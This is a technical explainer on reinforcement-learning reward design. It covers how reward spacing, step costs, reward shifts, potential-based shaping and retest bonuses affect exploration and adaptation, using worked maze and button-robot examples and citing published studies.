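The maze has ten rooms in a row, each with two doors that look alike. One door leads to the next room and the other leads back to the first room, so an agent in the first room can stay there by repeatedly using the door that leads back. The correct door in the tenth room opens onto a narrow ledge, where the agent reaches the exit with probability 0.6 and falls into a pit with probability 0.4. Either outcome ends the episode.

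### The same order with different spacing

Suppose the reward is +1 for the exit, −1 for the pit and 0 for everything else, without discounting. An agent that goes to the ledge earns 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 on average, so going there is better than idling. If the reward for the pit is −2 instead, the average is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and idling is better. The best choice changes even though the exit is still better than idling and idling is still better than the pit.

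If the exit pays $G$, idling pays $N$ in total and the pit pays $F$, the break-even probability is

$$p = \frac{N-F}{G-F}$$

| Exit | Idling | Pit | Break-even probability | Best policy at a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% | Try |
| +1 | 0 | −2 | 67% | Idle |
| +10 | 0 | −20 | 67% | Idle |
| +4 | 0 | −2 | 33% | Try |

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy, because only the relative spacing between rewards matters. So besides ranking the three outcomes correctly, the designer has to decide how much risk of the pit is acceptable for a chance at the exit.

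The neutral level needs more care when the agent receives it at every step, because it adds up. Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, studied this in a small grid where reaching the goal or lava ends the agent's run. They count one policy as better than another if the first reaches the goal sooner and more often and hits the lava later and less often. They drew 1,000 random reward functions that all ranked the goal above ordinary squares and ordinary squares above lava. For 90.5% of them, the policy that earned the most reward was worse in this sense than some other policy.

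Their remedy is a rule about spacing. If an ordinary step pays $r$ and the discount factor is $g$, wandering forever is worth $r + rg + rg^2 + \dots = r/(1-g)$. The lava must pay less than this and the goal must pay more:

$$r_{\text{lava}} < \frac{r}{1-g} < r_{\text{goal}}$$

Both versions of the maze satisfy the rule, since wandering there is worth 0, but going to the ledge is the better policy in only one of them. An agent that goes to the ledge reaches the exit more often than an idle agent but also falls more often, so neither policy is better on both counts. The rule excludes policies that nobody would want, but it doesn't determine whether an agent should risk the ledge or stay idle.

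### A reward at the goal or a cost at every step

We set the pit aside for now and consider only how long an untrained agent takes to find the ledge. Common rewards for such a task include +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and −1 for every step, including idling. Earlier researchers had concluded that simple agents could need exponentially many steps without an added exploration mechanism. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that changing the reward or the starting values is enough to make that number polynomial.

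The agent estimates the value of each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. After each action, it sets that action's estimate to the reward plus the highest estimate in the next room (multiplied by the discount factor, if there is one). If only reaching the goal is rewarded and the estimates start at zero, they all stay at zero until the agent first reaches the goal. Koenig (1997) points out in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* that such an agent doesn't record which actions it has tried. Until it reaches the goal, it chooses doors at random and needs ten correct choices in a row, which takes 2,046 steps on average. With 20 rooms, it would take about 2.1 million.

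With a cost of 1 per step and no discounting, the search might begin like this:

1. The agent uses the idle door and ends up in the same room. That door's estimate falls to −1.
2. The other door is still at 0, so the agent takes it. Its estimate also falls to −1.
3. In the second room, the agent picks the wrong door and returns to the start. The best estimate there is −1, so the wrong door's estimate becomes −1 − 1 = −2.
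4. When the agent next gets to the second room, the correct door is still at 0, so the agent takes it.

Even an agent that picks the wrong door whenever two estimates are tied reaches the ledge after 90 steps. Zero is an optimistic estimate here because every route has a negative total reward, so doors the agent hasn't tried look better than those it has. Koenig and Simmons's bound grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the number of rooms multiplies it by eight, compared with a factor of about a thousand for random search.

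Changing the starting values has the same effect. Suppose the agent keeps the goal reward but starts every estimate at 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying a door lowers that door's estimate to 0.9, so the agent prefers doors it hasn't tried, even though it receives no penalty.

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, showed that no method that starts without knowing the maze can improve on cubic growth in the worst case. A method that builds a map as it explores can still be much faster in some mazes. In one family of mazes with 101 states, the simple agent can need at least 62,475 steps, while an agent with a map needs at most 3,974. These results assume that every action has a predictable effect and that the agent keeps a separate estimate for each action.

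### How much better the best action looks

The step cost also makes good actions easier to distinguish from bad ones once the agent has learned the route. The *action gap* is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) calculated it for a chain of 60 states with the goal at one end and a discount factor of 0.95.

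| Reward | Action gap |
|---|---|
| +1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 0.0024 |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 |
| +1 at the goal and −1 per step | 0.0509 |

These numbers follow from how much a wasted step lowers the discounted return at the far end of the chain, 59 steps from the goal. Under the goal reward, it delays the +1 by one step, which reduces the reward's discounted value by 5%: $0.05 \times 0.95^{59} = 0.0024$. Under the step cost, it adds one more reward of −1 at the end of the route, which lowers the return by $0.95^{59} = 0.0485$. The combined reward has both effects, so its gap is the sum of the two.

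Agents learned faster with either reward that included a step cost than with the goal reward alone, and Sowerby and colleagues advise designers to penalize steps. Some of the difference in the gap comes from scale, because they kept all rewards between −1 and +1. A goal reward of 20 would also have a gap of 0.0485. But an agent starting from estimates of zero would still search at random until it first found that reward, so the step cost has another advantage that the gap doesn't measure.

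More frequent rewards do not always help. In the same chain, Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal every three states and reduced the penalty there from 1 to 0.7, which made learning slower than with no subgoals. Subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal sped up learning. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) removed a few unrewarded moves from a small maze, which raised the share of moves that carried a reward. An agent exploring at random then reached the exit less often.

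Zhou and colleagues turn the advice about rising rewards into a general design. They divide the states into *tiers*, from worst to best, with a reward of 0 for the goal and negative rewards for every other tier. Each tier's reward must be less than $1/(1-g)$ times the reward of the tier above it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ten-room maze could have these tiers:

| Tier | Reward per step |
|---|---|
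| Exit | 0 |
| Rooms 8 to 10 | −0.001 |
| Rooms 5 to 7 | −0.011 |
| Rooms 1 to 4 | −0.111 |

Staying in rooms 8 to 10 forever would give a total discounted penalty of 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01, which is less than the penalty for a single step in rooms 5 to 7. An agent therefore has a strong reason to move up a tier and never benefits from dropping back.

In four small grid worlds, agents found the goal sooner when the designers used more reward tiers. With neural networks, however, the researchers had to compress the steeply spaced rewards into the range from −1 to 0. In a maze of four connected rooms, using more than five tiers slowed learning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the compression, which left the upper tiers' rewards too close together to tell apart.

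### Adding the same number to every reward

A designer could also keep the spacing and move all the levels together. This is a *reward shift*. In a task that never ends, adding $b$ to every reward raises the value of every policy by

$$b + bg + bg^2 + \dots = \frac{b}{1-g}$$

Adding a constant $b$ to every reward raises the value of all policies by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) show in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that the shift still affects learning, because it acts like a change in the starting value estimates. An agent that receives the shifted rewards and starts with estimates of zero behaves like one that receives the original rewards and starts with estimates of $-b/(1-g)$, where $g$ is the discount factor.

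Suppose the maze is endless, so an agent that reaches the exit or the pit returns to the first room and carries on. The exit pays +1, the pit pays −1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Going to the ledge every time is worth 0.12, and idling is worth 0. Adding 0.1 to the reward at every step raises these values to 1.12 and 1.00, and subtracting 0.1 lowers them to −0.88 and −1.00. Going to the ledge stays ahead by 0.12 in every case.

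An agent whose estimates start at zero may use the idle door first. With a shift of +0.1, this raises the door's estimate to 0.1, above the untried door's 0. Each further use raises the estimate towards 1. Unless the agent sometimes acts at random, it stays in the first room forever, although trying is still the better policy. With a shift of −0.1, the idle door's estimate falls below zero, so the agent tries the other door next.

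In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a negative shift greatly sped up learning in a grid maze and did better than a bonus for rarely visited states. One reason is that an agent receives such a bonus only after reaching a new state, whereas a negative shift makes an untried action attractive beforehand. A positive shift helps when an agent must learn from a fixed set of recorded data. It makes actions missing from the data look bad, which is useful because the agent can't test them.

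The starting values can also be wrong for only part of a task. In *Reward function and initial values*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat trained an agent to swing up a pendulum using a reward equal to the height of its tip, which ranges from −1 to +1. With starting estimates of zero, untried actions looked good in the lower half of the swing, where rewards were negative. In the upper half, where rewards were positive, the agent preferred to repeat what it had already done, and it learned poorly. In a 20-by-20 maze, the agent found the goal faster when starting estimates were above the neutral level, but it kept exploring and so took longer routes for a while afterwards. The paper omits results for starting estimates below the neutral level because the agent took too long to reach the goal.

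### When ending the episode stops the payments

The argument that a shift doesn't change the best policy assumes that every policy collects the shift for the same number of steps. In the original maze, an agent that goes to the ledge stops after ten steps, while an idle agent continues. With the same discount factor of 0.9, the values are as follows.

| Shift | Trying, exit +1, pit −1 | Trying, exit +1, pit −2 | Idling |
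|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.57 | −0.73 | −1.00 |
| 0 | +0.08 | −0.08 | 0 |
| +0.1 | +0.73 | +0.57 | +1.00 |

Adding 0.1 to the reward at every step makes idling the best policy even with the milder pit, because the agent would stop collecting the extra reward once it reached the exit. If 0.1 is subtracted instead, trying for the exit becomes the best policy even with the worse pit, because the agent loses reward for every step it idles. A designer who wants a more active agent may welcome the second change, but it makes the agent take a risk that was not worth taking under the original reward.

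A larger negative shift can make failure an agent's best option. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 0.9, lava gives −0.1 and ordinary squares give 0. Subtracting 0.9 from each reward leaves 0 for the goal, −1 for lava and −0.9 for an ordinary square. Zhou and colleagues use this as one example to show that the order of the rewards isn't enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping into lava from an adjacent square is worth −0.9 − 0.9 = −1.8, while walking to a goal three steps away is worth −0.9 − 0.81 − 0.73 = −2.44. The agent does better by stepping into the lava because that ends the penalties sooner. Before the shift, it would have walked to the goal.

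This reward breaks the spacing rule. Wandering forever accumulates a penalty of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, while the penalty for lava is only 1. A designer who wants a step penalty should therefore keep its accumulated total below the penalty for failure.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often also want to reward progress, but a poorly chosen bonus can change which policy is best. Suppose that in the maze with the milder pit, the agent gets +0.1 for every correct door that leads to another room and nothing for going back. It can walk to the tenth room, take the wrong door back to the first and collect the bonuses again. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating this loop is worth 0.94, compared with 0.69 for going to the ledge.

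Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form. In the form they recommend, the designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$g\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

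$$\bigl(g\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr) + g\bigl(g\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr) + \dots = g^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the states that end an episode have a score of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same holds for an endless run with bounded scores, because $g^T$ shrinks to zero. The agent's actions don't affect where it starts, so the extra rewards change the return of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added reward guarantees this.

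In the maze, the designer could give the first room a score of 0, the second 0.1 and so on up to 0.9 for the tenth, with 0 for the exit and the pit. At a discount factor of 0.9, the first correct door earns the agent an extra 0.09, and a wrong door in the seventh room loses it 0.6. Idling in the first room earns nothing extra. The step out of the tenth room loses 0.9 whether it leads to the exit or the pit. After discounting, this loss exactly cancels the bonuses from the way there. The agent no longer gains by circling, because each return to the first room also cancels the bonuses.

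The same formula can add a step penalty without giving the agent a reason to fail on purpose. If every room has a score of 1 and the exit and the pit have 0, each ordinary step earns an extra 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the last step earns an extra −1. An agent that kept moving forever would lose the same discounted total, 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so it gains nothing by ending the episode early.

Because potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, it can't give the agent a reason to act when that policy is to idle. If the pit's reward is −2, no choice of scores will make the ledge worth trying. The designer would have to change the actual reward or the agent's chance of success.

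Reward shaping also requires a designer to know which steps matter and to reward them promptly, and the designer may not know the task that well. In experiments by Molinghen and Lenaerts, several agents had to block laser beams for one another to reach an exit. The agents learned much faster when they received a shaped reward for crossing a beam, but the learned policies got worse as the researchers increased the delay before that reward, up to four steps.

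Finally, shaping can slow the search for the best policy. Suppose the designer sets each room's score to minus its distance from the end, so that the first room has a score of −10. Idling there now earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = +1 at every step. If the agent's estimates start at zero, the estimate for the idle door rises, and the agent has no reason to try the other door. Zhou and colleagues observed this effect when they used their negative tier rewards as potentials: agents that started from estimates of zero learned orders of magnitude more slowly than with a plain step cost. A designer can avoid this by adding a constant that makes every room's score positive, because the differences between scores still guide the agent equally well.

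### Potentials for what the agent has learned

An exploration bonus depends on the agent's past experience, so a score for each room can't express it. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) brings shaping and exploration bonuses into one theory by making the agent's entire experience part of the state. BAMDP stands for *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent treats learning about its unknown environment as part of the task.

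They divide the value of the agent's situation into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what its current position would be worth given only its initial beliefs. The *value of information* is how much more it can expect to earn because of what it has learned since. Rewards for getting closer to a goal concern the first part, and bonuses for novelty concern the second. A bonus that matches neither value misleads the agent. For example, an agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict may watch a television that changes channels at random, although nothing there will help it earn more.

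One of their examples is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed with a reliable supply of food. It takes a penalty of 5 to reach a nearby bush, which has a 10% chance of being a richer source. If the discount factor is high enough, the caterpillar should try the bush, stay if the food is better, and otherwise return to the weed for good. With a low discount factor, it should stay on the weed.

Lidayan and colleagues then apply the potential formula to the agent's whole history. In the maze, the potential could be the number of rooms the agent has seen so far. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has seen three rooms gets 0.9 × 4 − 3 = +0.6 for discovering a fourth, and −0.3 for any step that discovers nothing, including idling. Once the agent has seen all ten rooms, it gets −1 for every step, whatever it does. This constant reward shift does not change the best policy here because the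 theory treats training as one continuous run, including restarts.

They prove that no agent can settle on a policy that sacrifices real reward to maximize the bonus if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. The number of rooms seen meets both conditions. They also designed a potential of this kind for Mountain Car, where it improved exploration.

### Why a step cost can help and an effort cost can hurt

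Koenig and Simmons's result seems to conflict with the earlier cases because the tasks differ in whether the agent can avoid the cost by idling. In the earlier cases, motor costs kept a car in its valley, and small penalties stopped every agent in MysteryPath from reaching the goal.

Suppose every door in the maze gives a reward of −0.1 except the idle door, which gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent's estimates start at zero. The agent eventually takes the correct door out of the first room, and its estimate for that door falls to −0.1. The next time it picks a wrong door, it returns to the first room, where its estimate for the idle door is still 0, so it idles forever. It reaches the ledge only if it guesses correctly in all nine remaining rooms on its first trip, which happens in one run out of 512.

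If the idle door also costs 0.1 and the other doors cost the same as before, the idle door's estimated value falls each time the agent uses it, and the agent soon tries another door. A uniform step cost removes the free option that a selective cost creates.

A Mountain Car experiment in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers used a version with three possible actions and a longer valley, which makes the goal harder to find. They compared a reward of +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere with a reward of −1 per step. Under both, they tested whether returning the car to its starting point at random times during training helped.

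With the goal reward, resetting at a moderate rate sped up learning because the car reached the goal more often. With the step cost, resetting made little difference, and very frequent resets were slightly harmful. The researchers conclude that finding the goal was no longer the main obstacle. Unlike the car in the version with motor costs, this car could not reduce its penalties by standing still.

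The evidence is indirect because the experiment didn't include a selective cost. The researchers also tuned the learning settings separately for each reward, so the results don't show how much faster the car learned with the step cost. In the ordinary, shorter valley, the car found the goal reliably under both rewards.

The benefit also depends on how the agent learns. A policy gradient agent has no optimistic estimates for untried actions. If every unsuccessful episode has the same length, a uniform cost lowers their returns and the baseline by the same amount, so it cancels out. The cost then doesn't push the agent towards idling, as a selective cost would, but nothing draws the agent towards the goal before its first success either.

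Sometimes effort uses more energy than idling, as when a motor draws electricity. The designer can then keep the penalty on effort and add a uniform penalty to every action, including idling. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for idling and 0.2 for every other door. After the agent has taken the door out of the first room once, that door's estimate is −0.2. If the agent returns and idles, the idle door's estimate falls to −0.1, then −0.19, then −0.27, and after three idle steps the agent leaves again. The extra penalty for effort still favours shorter routes, but the agent can no longer avoid all penalties by staying in the first room.

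## When the world changes and zero stops being the best choice

In most of the tasks so far, the rules stayed the same throughout training, so an agent that had correctly learned to do nothing could keep doing nothing. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton (1990) tested what happens when the rules change. He used two small mazes in which the agent earns a reward each time it reaches the goal.

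In the first maze, a short route was open for 1,000 steps. Then a wall closed it and a longer route opened. Averaged over 50 runs, agents that learned action values found the new route after about 800 steps. In the second maze, only a long route was open for 3,000 steps, and then a shortcut opened without disturbing it. Of the three agents, only Dyna-Q+ ever switched to the shortcut, because it adds value to actions it hasn't tried for a long time.

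If a new wall blocks the agent's usual route, the agent runs into it and its rewards stop. If a shortcut opens instead, the agent keeps earning rewards on the long route, and all its predictions still come true. Occasional random moves rarely find the shortcut, just as they rarely find the treasure in Deep Sea.

### Why an idle agent gets no warning

Suppose pressing a button reduces a robot's reward by 0.1 and does nothing else. After one press, the robot rightly leaves the button alone and earns zero. Later an engineer repairs the button, and each press now earns 0.3, or 0.2 after the 0.1 penalty. Idling still earns zero, so the robot observes no change and keeps idling, which was optimal before the repair but is now a learning failure.

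A robot that regularly presses a working button would discover a breakdown at once, because its reward would fall from +0.2 to −0.1. The idle robot's problem resembles the hot stove effect, except that the robot's low estimate was correct when it stopped pressing.

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) give a business example in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*. A store that sells out every week learns that customers wanted everything it stocked, but not whether they would have bought more. Updating the store's sales model with its own data doesn't help, because the data contain no larger orders. Parikh and colleagues prove that the total loss can grow with the square of time if the untried action keeps improving. If pressing the button breaks even today and improves by 0.001 points per step, an idle robot will have missed about 500 points after 1,000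 steps and 2,000 points after 2,000 steps.

Some methods restart exploration when they detect a change. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) shows that ordinary Q-learning can keep following an obsolete policy once its random exploration has decayed. It proposes resetting the exploration rate when a statistical test finds a significant change in performance. That works when a button breaks and performance drops, but the idle robot's performance is zero both before and after the repair, so the test would never trigger.

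### A shortcut through lava

Modern agents can fail in the same way. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained three agents in a small grid where stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. The agents learned to walk around the lava, which took about 18 steps. Then the lava became harmless, opening a route of about 6 steps.

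PPO needed 139,000 steps to adapt to the shortcut, and WorldCloner, Balloch's agent that learns explicit rules about its surroundings, needed 83,000. DreamerV2, a version of the Dreamer algorithm, hadn't found the shortcut after 2.5 million steps. Its model still predicted that lava was deadly, and it kept taking the same route, so no new data contradicted the model. In the opposite test, where harmless lava became deadly, DreamerV2 adapted in about 1.05 million steps, half as many as PPO needed.

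These are averages over three runs. The agents had little to gain from the shortcut, which raised the score only from 0.972 to 0.991. Balloch also compared plain PPO with ten versions that used different exploration methods, and only some of them found a lava shortcut. One method, which adds random noise to the network's weights, adapted fastest when a door needed a different key, but it failed on the shortcut. Balloch suggests this is because a shortcut doesn't lower performance, so nothing forces the agent to explore more.

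### How Dyna-Q+ decides when to try again

Dyna-Q+ combines Q-learning with a *model*, here a record of what each action did the last time the agent tried it. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. Take the action with the highest estimated value, and observe the reward and the next state.
2. Update that action's value from the result.
3. Store the result in the model and restart a clock for that action in that state.
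4. Plan by picking past actions at random, looking up their results in the model and updating their values as if they had just happened. Sutton's agents did this ten times per real step.
5. During planning, add a bonus to each recorded reward that grows with the time on the action's clock.

If the agent last tried an action $\tau$ steps ago and the model predicts a reward of $r$, planning uses

$$r + k\sqrt{\tau}$$

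where the designer chooses $k$. For actions that the agent has never tried, the model assumes a reward of zero and no movement, so their bonuses grow too.

Without the bonus, the agent can't discover the shortcut by planning, because its model still contains a wall there. The bonus raises the value of actions the agent hasn't tried for a long time, and planning carries that value back to earlier states, so the agent can make a long trip just to test one square.

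The model predicts a reward of −0.1 for pressing the robot's button. With $k = 0.01$, the bonus after 100 steps is $0.01 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.1$, which exactly offsets that loss. Idling gets no bonus because the robot has just done it, so the robot presses the button soon afterwards. If the button is still broken, the bonus resets to zero and the robot waits about another 100 steps. If the button works, the model now predicts +0.2, and planning quickly raises the value of pressing it to match.

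In general, the bonus covers a cost of $c$ when $k\sqrt{\tau} = c$, so the retest interval is

$$\tau = \left(\frac{c}{k}\right)^2$$

Doubling the cost makes the interval between retests four times as long. At $k = 0.01$, the agent retests an action that costs 0.2 about every 400 steps, and one that costs 1 about every 10,000.

The agent retries a long route of small penalties much sooner than a single action with the same total penalty, because every step of the route earns its own bonus. With $k = 0.001$, a 50-step route with a penalty of 0.01 per step becomes attractive after about 100 time steps, while a single action with a penalty of 0.50 takes 250,000.

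### What retesting costs in a stable world

If the button stays broken, the robot loses $c$ once every $(c/k)^2$ steps, or $k^2/c$ per step on average. Over 10,000 steps with $k = 0.01$, it presses the button about 100 times and loses 10 points. If $k$ is five times larger, it presses 2,500 times and loses 250 points, 25 times as much.

Sutton's results show this loss on a small scale. Dyna-Q+ learned the original long route faster than the other agents, but then earned slightly less until the shortcut opened. He suggested that a separate learning process could adjust $k$ to how often the environment changes. *Tracking Drift* (2026) describes the same trade-off for current deep learning methods: too little exploration slows recovery after a change, and too much wastes experience in stable periods.

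The best interval depends on how likely a change is. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step that the button starts working, after which each press earns 0.2 net of its cost. A robot that retests every $\tau$ steps makes about $10{,}000/\tau$ useless presses before the repair, and then takes another $\tau/2$ steps on average to discover it. Its expected loss is

$$\frac{10{,}000\,c}{\tau} + 0.2 \times \frac{\tau}{2}$$

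The loss is smallest at $\tau = \sqrt{100{,}000\,c}$. For a cost of 0.1, the best interval is 100 steps, which is also the interval Dyna-Q+ uses with $k = 0.01$. But the best interval grows with the square root of the cost, while the Dyna-Q+ interval grows with its square. For an action with a cost of 0.4, Dyna-Q+ waits 1,600 steps and loses about 160 points, mostly because of the delay. Retesting every 200 steps would reduce the loss to 40. A value of $k$ that suits low-cost actions can leave high-cost ones untested for far too long.

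### Letting old estimates fade

Dyna-Q+ needs a clock for every action in every state, which is impractical when there are too many states to list. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, make old value estimates fade instead, an idea they took from models of how rodents choose between options whose payoffs change. Their method adds a simple procedure to ordinary Q-learning:

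1. Learn from the latest real action as usual.
2. Pick a state at random from all possible states, whether or not the agent has been there.
3. Move the value of every action in that state a small fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a fixed baseline $b$:

$$Q \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q + \eta\, b$$

Ordinary learning keeps correcting the values of states the agent visits often, while the values of other states drift to the baseline. In a neural network, the method adds a term to the training error that pulls the network's estimates at randomly chosen states towards the faded values. The method doesn't need to detect changes or restart learning.

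The baseline determines whether the robot ever presses its button again. With $b = 0$, the button's estimate rises from −0.1 towards 0 but never exceeds the value of idling. With $b = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the estimate passes zero after 110 updates. The table compares how many steps this takes for different costs, assuming that the robot makes one update per step and that constant practice keeps the estimate for idling at zero.

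| Cost of the action | Time-based bonus, $k = 0.01$ | Fading, $b = 0.05$, $\eta = 0.01$ | Best interval in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 steps | 110 steps | 100 steps |
| 0.2 | 400 | 161 | 141 |
| 0.4 | 1,600 | 219 | 200 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 303 | 316 |

Fading comes close to the best interval here only because $b$ and $\eta$ suit the example. If the button never starts working, fading loses more points on costly actions than the time-based bonus does. With a penalty of 1 per press, fading loses about 33 points over 10,000 steps, compared with 1 point for the time-based bonus.

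A fixed baseline also stops working once the agent earns more. A robot that earns 0.2 per press has no reason to try an alternative whose estimate has faded to 0.05. A time-based bonus keeps growing, so it eventually exceeds any fixed difference in value.

Dyna-Q+ keeps its record of what an action did, while fading erases it. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that erasing everything at fixed intervals wastes usable information, so erasing only some of it may be better. But fading erases most where the agent rarely goes, which can include places it avoids because they are dangerous. With an optimistic baseline, the agent would gradually come to value dangerous actions, such as stepping into lava.

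### Tests of fading estimates

Störck and colleagues tested the method on six tasks that changed during training, with ten runs each. Adding it to the original algorithm improved results on all six. It raised the average score during training from 98.9 to 394.3 on a task where a cart balancing a pole gradually lost motor force, and from −187.3 to −177.3 on a version of Mountain Car with a weakening engine and a uniform step cost. PPO scored higher on both tasks, with 475.5 and −147.8, probably because it learns only from recent experience. But PPO failed to learn a task in which the agent had to choose between two boxes and the correct one sometimes switched.

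The fading method had the best average rank across the six tasks, but its lead was not statistically significant. It also improved learning on five of the six tasks when nothing changed, so its benefit does not come only from adapting to change. Fading may have helped partly by keeping the neural network from greatly overestimating values in rarely visited states.

The researchers also used high baselines to encourage exploration in tasks that don't change. In one, *RiverSwim*, a swimmer moves along a row of six positions in a river. Swimming with the current always works, and doing so at the downstream end earns 5 points. Swimming against the current moves the swimmer upstream only 35% of the time, or 40% from the downstream end, and otherwise leaves it in place or pushes it back. Each attempt to swim against the current at the upstream end earns 10,000 points.

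In RiverSwim, always swimming downstream earns 1,000 points in a 200-step episode, so a single attempt at the far end is worth as much as ten such episodes. There is no penalty for effort, but a swimmer that heads upstream gives up the 5 points per step. With a baseline of 5,000, the agent explored better than the same algorithm without fading. Störck and colleagues plot the scores over ten runs but don't tabulate them.

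On Deep Sea, where the agent takes small penalties before reaching the treasure, the method reliably solved grids with 50 rows and occasionally solved grids with 70. On grids with 30 or more rows, it did better than an ensemble of neural networks with random starting values. The baseline started at 100, about a hundred times the best possible return, and fell to 1 over the first third of training.

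These two tests show that optimistic fading can help an agent find a distant reward, but not that it helps when the reward appears later. On RiverSwim, the number of states the method sampled fell to a minimum over the first quarter of training. On Deep Sea, the final baseline of 1 was slightly above the best return of 0.99, so the agent kept a weak incentive to retest. That incentive might lead the diver back if treasure appeared in a previously empty chest, but the experiment didn't test this.

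### Which costs and bonuses should stay after training

Designers usually want exploration bonuses to disappear. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that they should "naturally fade to zero" once the agent understands how its surroundings work. In a stable world, this saves the agent from useless tests. But if the world changes, the agent's understanding may be out of date, and the faded bonus won't return unless something triggers it.

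Suppose the bonus for pressing the button is $0.2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of presses so far. After 25 presses the bonus is 0.04, less than the 0.1 penalty for pressing. If the robot then idles, $n$ stays at 25 and the bonus stays at 0.04, whereas a bonus based on elapsed time would keep growing.

The bonus in UCB1, the upper-confidence rule from the gambling example, grows while the learner idles, but very slowly. If the gamble kept losing, the learner would retry it in round 8,104 and not again until round 13,360. If the gamble became profitable just after round 8,104, the learner would not notice for more than 5,000 rounds.

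Penalties for real costs, such as electricity, should also stay after training, because the agent needs them to judge whether the action is worthwhile after a change. A uniform penalty per step can make an agent try each action at first, but it doesn't replace a retest bonus. If the penalty is 0.1 per step for idling and 0.2 for pressing a broken button, the robot eventually learns both values and then idles permanently.

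The agent must also keep learning, because a retest bonus is useless if the agent can't update its estimates after the test. Störck and colleagues included agents that stopped learning early in training, and these scored lowest on five of the six changing tasks.

Adding the time-based bonus to the actual reward, instead of using it only in planning, changes the interval between presses because the agent can earn more by letting the bonus build up. Its average profit per step from pressing a broken button is $(k\sqrt{\tau} - c)/\tau$, which is highest at $\tau = (2c/k)^2$. With a cost of 0.1 and $k = 0.01$, an agent that maximized this average would wait 400 steps instead of 100. Performance scores should leave the bonus out, since otherwise useless presses would look profitable.

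### Scheduled tests and their limits

Designers can also schedule retests directly. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines an ordinary learning algorithm with forced tests and a change detector. The method tries a selected set of actions in turn, lets the ordinary algorithm choose for a while and then repeats the tests. When the detector finds that an action's average reward has changed, the algorithm restarts from scratch. Testing more often detects changes sooner but gives up more reward.

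In tests of 50,000 rounds, the method generally did better than its competitors. When the rewards drifted very slowly, a competing method that gave old data less weight had 3.4 and 7.3 times as much regret in two of the three kinds of task. But when the rewards drifted faster, the competing method did better in two of the three.

These results are weak evidence that forced tests would help the idle robot. With one action to test and no change detected yet, the published formula gives an interval of about 52,000 rounds between forced tests, longer than the whole experiment. The researchers also gave the detector the results of the algorithm's ordinary choices, and they report that this often revealed changes before a round of forced tests was complete. An idle robot's ordinary choices would give the detector no information about the button, because the robot never presses it.

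### When retesting is not worth it

A test is worthwhile only if enough time remains to use what it reveals. If the button has a probability $p$ of working, each press would then earn $G$ after its cost, and $h$ steps remain, the robot should test roughly when

$$p\,G\,h > c$$

With a penalty of 0.1 and a gain of 0.2 per press, the button must have at least a 0.5% chance of working to be worth testing if 100 steps remain, and a 5% chance if only 10 remain. If a working button produces a reward only some of the time, one press may not show whether it works, so a reliable test carries a larger penalty.

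Parikh and colleagues prove that an agent can't detect a hidden change without risking some reward, because every test loses reward if nothing has changed and the untried action is worse. With open-ended exploration, these losses have no limit and can end in bankruptcy. A time-based bonus has the same weakness because it eventually outweighs any finite penalty. A robot that could destroy itself therefore needs a firm limit on what it may test.

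Parikh and colleagues propose that an organization with many similar machines test on a random sample for a fixed period, with a cap on the loss predicted by a simulator. In their simulation of vending machines, when stocking mistakes were cheap, no strategy beat keeping the original policy by more than a few percent. When mistakes were expensive and demand changed at only a few machines, updating from ordinary sales data did best. When demand changed at many machines, limited experiments did best in most cases, although Thompson sampling did better when the changes were slowest.

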